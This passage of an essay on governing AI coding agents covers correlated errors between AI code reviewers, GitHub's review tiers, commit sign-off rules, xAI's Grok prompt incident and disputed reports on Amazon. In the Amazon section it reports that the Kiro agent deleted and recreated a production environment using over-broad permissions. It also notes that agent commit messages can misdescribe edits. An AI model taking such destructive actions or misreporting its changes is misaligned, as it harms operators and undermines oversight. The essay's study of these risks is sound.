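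$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

If two reviewers each miss 40% of defects and their errors are independent, both miss 16%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 28%. With a correlation of 1, they miss the same 40%, so the second review adds an approval to the record but catches no more defects.

GitHub tests AI code reviewers on ReviewBench, a set of 219 pull requests from open-source projects. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) explains that the benchmark's list of known problems comes from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that in GitHub's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs at a budget of $3 per review, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%.

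Using two companies' models reduced the share of missed bugs from 38.7% to 33.8%, or by about an eighth. Adding a second reviewer that was as good as the best single-model setup and made completely independent errors would have reduced the share to about 15%. This comparison favors the second reviewer slightly, because the two models shared one budget, while a full second review would have doubled it. The result shows the benefit of using different models on a fixed budget, but doesn't directly measure how correlated their errors are.

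Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg measured the correlation more directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study did not test code review, and its models are now old. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that two models make independent errors just because they come from different companies.

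Some errors are random, so even a second run of the same model can help. GitHub combined several runs into one review for its cheapest tier and found that recall, the share of problems caught, rose by 13.6% in production relative to a single reviewer. It now offers three tiers:

| Tier | Reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lite | Four, with a vote | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
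| Balanced | Three, plus one that checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
| Max | Eight across three models, plus one that checks their findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

GitHub tested Max only on its own and Microsoft's internal reviews, so its 67% isn't strictly comparable with the others. At these prices, Max would cost the shop about $160 a day for twenty edits, far less than running its full test suite on each one. But Max would miss about a third of the issues.

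The vote in the Lite tier is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it reduces the benefit of having independent reviewers. If only one of the four reviewers notices that a change exposes other customers' orders, the finding can be dropped for falling below the threshold. For payments and permissions, the shop should have someone investigate every warning, even if only one reviewer raises it.

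Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they have the same information. The diff and the logs don't mention the rival's order numbers, so a model given only those would miss the problem, whichever company trained it. The automated reviewer that eventually found Claude Code's idle-session bug also needed enough of the surrounding code. GitHub's additional reviewer can open files outside the proposed change, which should help. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* describes another arrangement, Rubber Duck, in which a GPT model critiques a Claude model's work. If the second model reads only the first model's summary of the problem, it may repeat the same misunderstanding.

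The shop can measure how often the two reviewers miss the same faults. It could plant 100 known faults in otherwise good changes and have both reviewers examine all of them. If the first misses 40 and the second catches only 12 of those, the second review adds much less than its overall success rate of 60% suggests. Two engineers who trained together may share blind spots too, and few companies have checked. Until the shop has measured this, it seems best to treat a second model's review as another test. It can block a release, but its approval shouldn't replace a person's where the rule requires one.

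### Signatures and sign-off

A commit's cryptographic signature shows which account made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. SLSA requires a repository to authenticate those who act in it and, from SLSA's second level up, to record who made each change and when. Copilot's commits meet this standard. They are signed, list Copilot as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and link to a log of the agent's session.

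When an engineer signs a commit, colleagues tend to assume that she has read it and stands behind it. An agent's signature doesn't justify that assumption, because it proves only that the right program made the change, and the program may have misinterpreted the task.

The Linux kernel records who is responsible for a patch separately from which AI tool helped write it. Every patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the submitter certifies their right to contribute the code. The kernel's policy on AI coding assistants forbids agents from adding this line because only a person can make the legal certification. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that its license is compatible, and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the tool and model version.

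This is a good rule, but it depends on people reading what they sign. A tired maintainer could already sign off on a colleague's patch after only skimming it. Agents make this more tempting because there are more patches and they look tidier.

Scheduled agents create another difficulty because nobody starts each task. GitHub attributes their work to the person who created the automation and prevents that person from approving it. This works while the creator is still on the team and remembers what the automation does. If an engineer sets up a nightly agent in March and moves to another team in June, the agent will keep producing changes under her name. The organization should require the owner to renew the automation every few months and stop the agent if she doesn't.

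Shared sessions make it even harder to tell who counts as an independent reviewer, because any participant could have shaped the result. A German article, *GitHub*, reports that several people can steer Copilot together in a Microsoft Teams conversation, though only those with write access can make it change code. To address this, GitHub offers an optional extra approval for pull requests that start in these conversations.

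### The commit message

Under CM-3, an organization documents its decisions on changes, and NIST describes the process as including a justification for each change. Reviewers usually find that justification in the commit message and assume it honestly states the author's intent.

Human authors often don't explain their changes in the commit message, as the prompt histories that Tafreshipour and colleagues studied show. When the message is only "Update prompts", the reviewer can at least see that it explains nothing. An agent writes a clear explanation every time, but that explanation is also generated text and may be incomplete. For example, "Strip '#' so that order lookups succeed" may accurately describe one edit in a diff that also raises the number of retries.

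The session log that GitHub links to each commit is better evidence of what the agent did, because it records the actions. But the log can be very long, and the same model wrote the explanations in it. A simpler check is for a program to compare the files the agent said it would change with the files in the diff. The gate can also check the prediction in a change contract.

None of this shows whether the shop should want the change. In Mushkani's repository for public-sector prompts, people have to state separately whether a change is desirable, and maintainers record a rationale when they accept one. For questions where values conflict, contributors must also supply at least one counter-prompt so that reviewers see an alternative. Reviewers could then compare the support manager's refund rule with one that protects the shop against fraud.

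### The author on call

In a 2006 interview, Amazon's CTO, Werner Vogels, described the company's approach to operations as "You build it, you run it". An engineer who may have to get up at night to fix her own change has a reason to make it carefully. She also remembers roughly what she did and has the authority to undo it.

An agent can be available at three in the morning and may find a fault faster than a human author would. But a new session has no record of the change unless the harness stored one, and by then the provider may have retired the model that wrote the change. The agent also has no personal stake in whether a release goes well. It can help with the diagnosis, but someone else has to decide whether to stop refunds, contact customers or accept a loss.

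The shop can replace some of what the author used to contribute by using the release record to name an employee on duty in the author's place, identify the last good bundle, and link to the evidence behind the change. NIST's CM-3 also includes automatic responses to unauthorized changes, such as halting part of a system or alerting staff. These measures restore the knowledge and the authority fairly well. They don't restore the incentive unless the employee on duty can also refuse changes or slow the agent down, because otherwise she is responsible for edits she can't control.

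### Restraint learned from incidents

Experienced engineers also hold back changes that nobody has forbidden. They may leave the payment code alone in the week before Christmas because they remember a year when someone changed it then and caused problems. Few release procedures include this caution, since most teams never had to write it down.

An optional part of NIST's CM-3 lets an organization prevent changes under circumstances it defines, and CM-5 mentions change windows, the only times when changes may occur. With an agent, the organization would have to turn its unwritten habits into such rules. For example, it could forbid changes to payments in December, changes while an incident is open, and releases when no one is on duty to watch them. Without such rules, an agent that works every night would also end the quiet weekends and holidays seen at Facebook.

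After one bad migration, an engineer becomes more careful about migrations in general, but a test case made from that incident only teaches an agent to avoid one particular error. Having the agent read the team's incident reports before it proposes a change may also work, although it could cite an old incident correctly and still miss its relevance to new code. For the riskiest parts of the system, a short list of files that an agent may never change alone seems more dependable.

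### Grok, May 2025

The best-known failure of prompt review involved a change made by a person. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of xAI's Grok bot on the social network X. The bot began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, was unauthorized and violated its internal policies.

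xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. The statement admitted that the person had circumvented it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

Version control doesn't stop an employee who can write directly to the live prompt, so Dingler's description of the published prompts and mandatory review as, in effect, version control seems slightly off. xAI lacked enforcement, which would be an automated mechanism that prohibits changes until the designated people have approved them (NIST's CM-3) and a limit on who can alter the live system (CM-5).

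Under SLSA's concept of continuity, an organization can claim that a control has protected a branch only since the revision at which the control started. If the control lapses, that starting point moves to the revision at which it resumes. The record would show the break if an administrator, or an agent with permission to edit repository settings, switched off required review for an hour one night.

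Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice a strange instruction, but only after it is live and only if the published copy matches the one in use. The monitoring team is probably the most expensive remedy, but it is the only one that would still help if both review and publication failed.

### The reports about Amazon

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 had followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. People familiar with the incident said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they didn't.

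Amazon disputed this account. It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for examining costs, in one region in mainland China. It attributed the incident to user error, namely an access role with broader permissions than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

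In both accounts, an agent acted with an engineer's permissions, which were too broad. The dispute is about which of these to call the cause. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated to delete a production environment to fix a small fault. People who write access rules sometimes rely on that hesitation without noticing. Amazon's remedy, a second person's review, supplies some of that hesitation.

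In March, the *Financial Times* reported on a series of outages in Amazon's retail business. An internal note had listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. It said that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, a rule that applied only to agent-written changes would not have covered the engineer's change, because the author of record was a person.

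Outsiders can't settle either dispute without the internal reports. The cases are decent evidence that an agent needs narrower permissions than the engineer who starts it, but readers can infer little from them about how often agents cause outages compared with engineers.

### Good evidence or a named owner

Some people argue that authorship shouldn't matter, because a change that passes strong tests, a canary and an independent check of payments works equally well whoever wrote it. Humans also write vague commit messages, approve diffs they haven't read and, at xAI, bypass review altogether. Requiring a human name may make a bad change look safe and delay a good one.

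Weak evidence suggests that authorship does matter. Help Net Security cites a study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, in which AI-generated code caused nearly twice as many critical problems in production as peer-reviewed code written by engineers. But the AI code may not have been peer-reviewed, which could account for much of the gap.

A team that ignores who wrote a change needs better tests than most teams have, because much more testing has to replace the evidence in the author's record. With the earlier gate, which lets through 5% of bad changes, 87% of the agent's accepted changes were good. For a careful engineer, 90% of whose proposals are good, the figure would be 99.3%. To bring the agent's accepted changes up to that standard, the gate could let through only about one bad change in 420. To show this with 95% confidence, the team would have to deliberately submit about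 1,260 bad changes and see the gate stop every one. The same argument would favor the agent if its proposals turned out to be better than the engineers'.

People who want a named person behind every change are mostly concerned with what happens after it is released. Dingler cites Air Canada, whose support chatbot invented a refund policy that a tribunal then held the airline to. A customer whose refund is misdirected will also turn to the shop, and someone there needs the authority to return the money and stop the agent. NIST's requirement for two individuals and the kernel's sign-off both establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong.

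A person can't own twenty edits a day if owning an edit means reading every line of it, but she could take responsibility for a class of changes, such as corrections to how the agent reads order numbers. She would set limits on the class, approve the tests, watch the results and have the power to stop the changes. Changes to refund rules or permissions would still need her approval one at a time, because tests can show what a new rule does but not whether the shop should adopt it. Cloudflare's feature file had no human author either, but the company could still make its engineers responsible for the query that generated the file and the program that loaded it.
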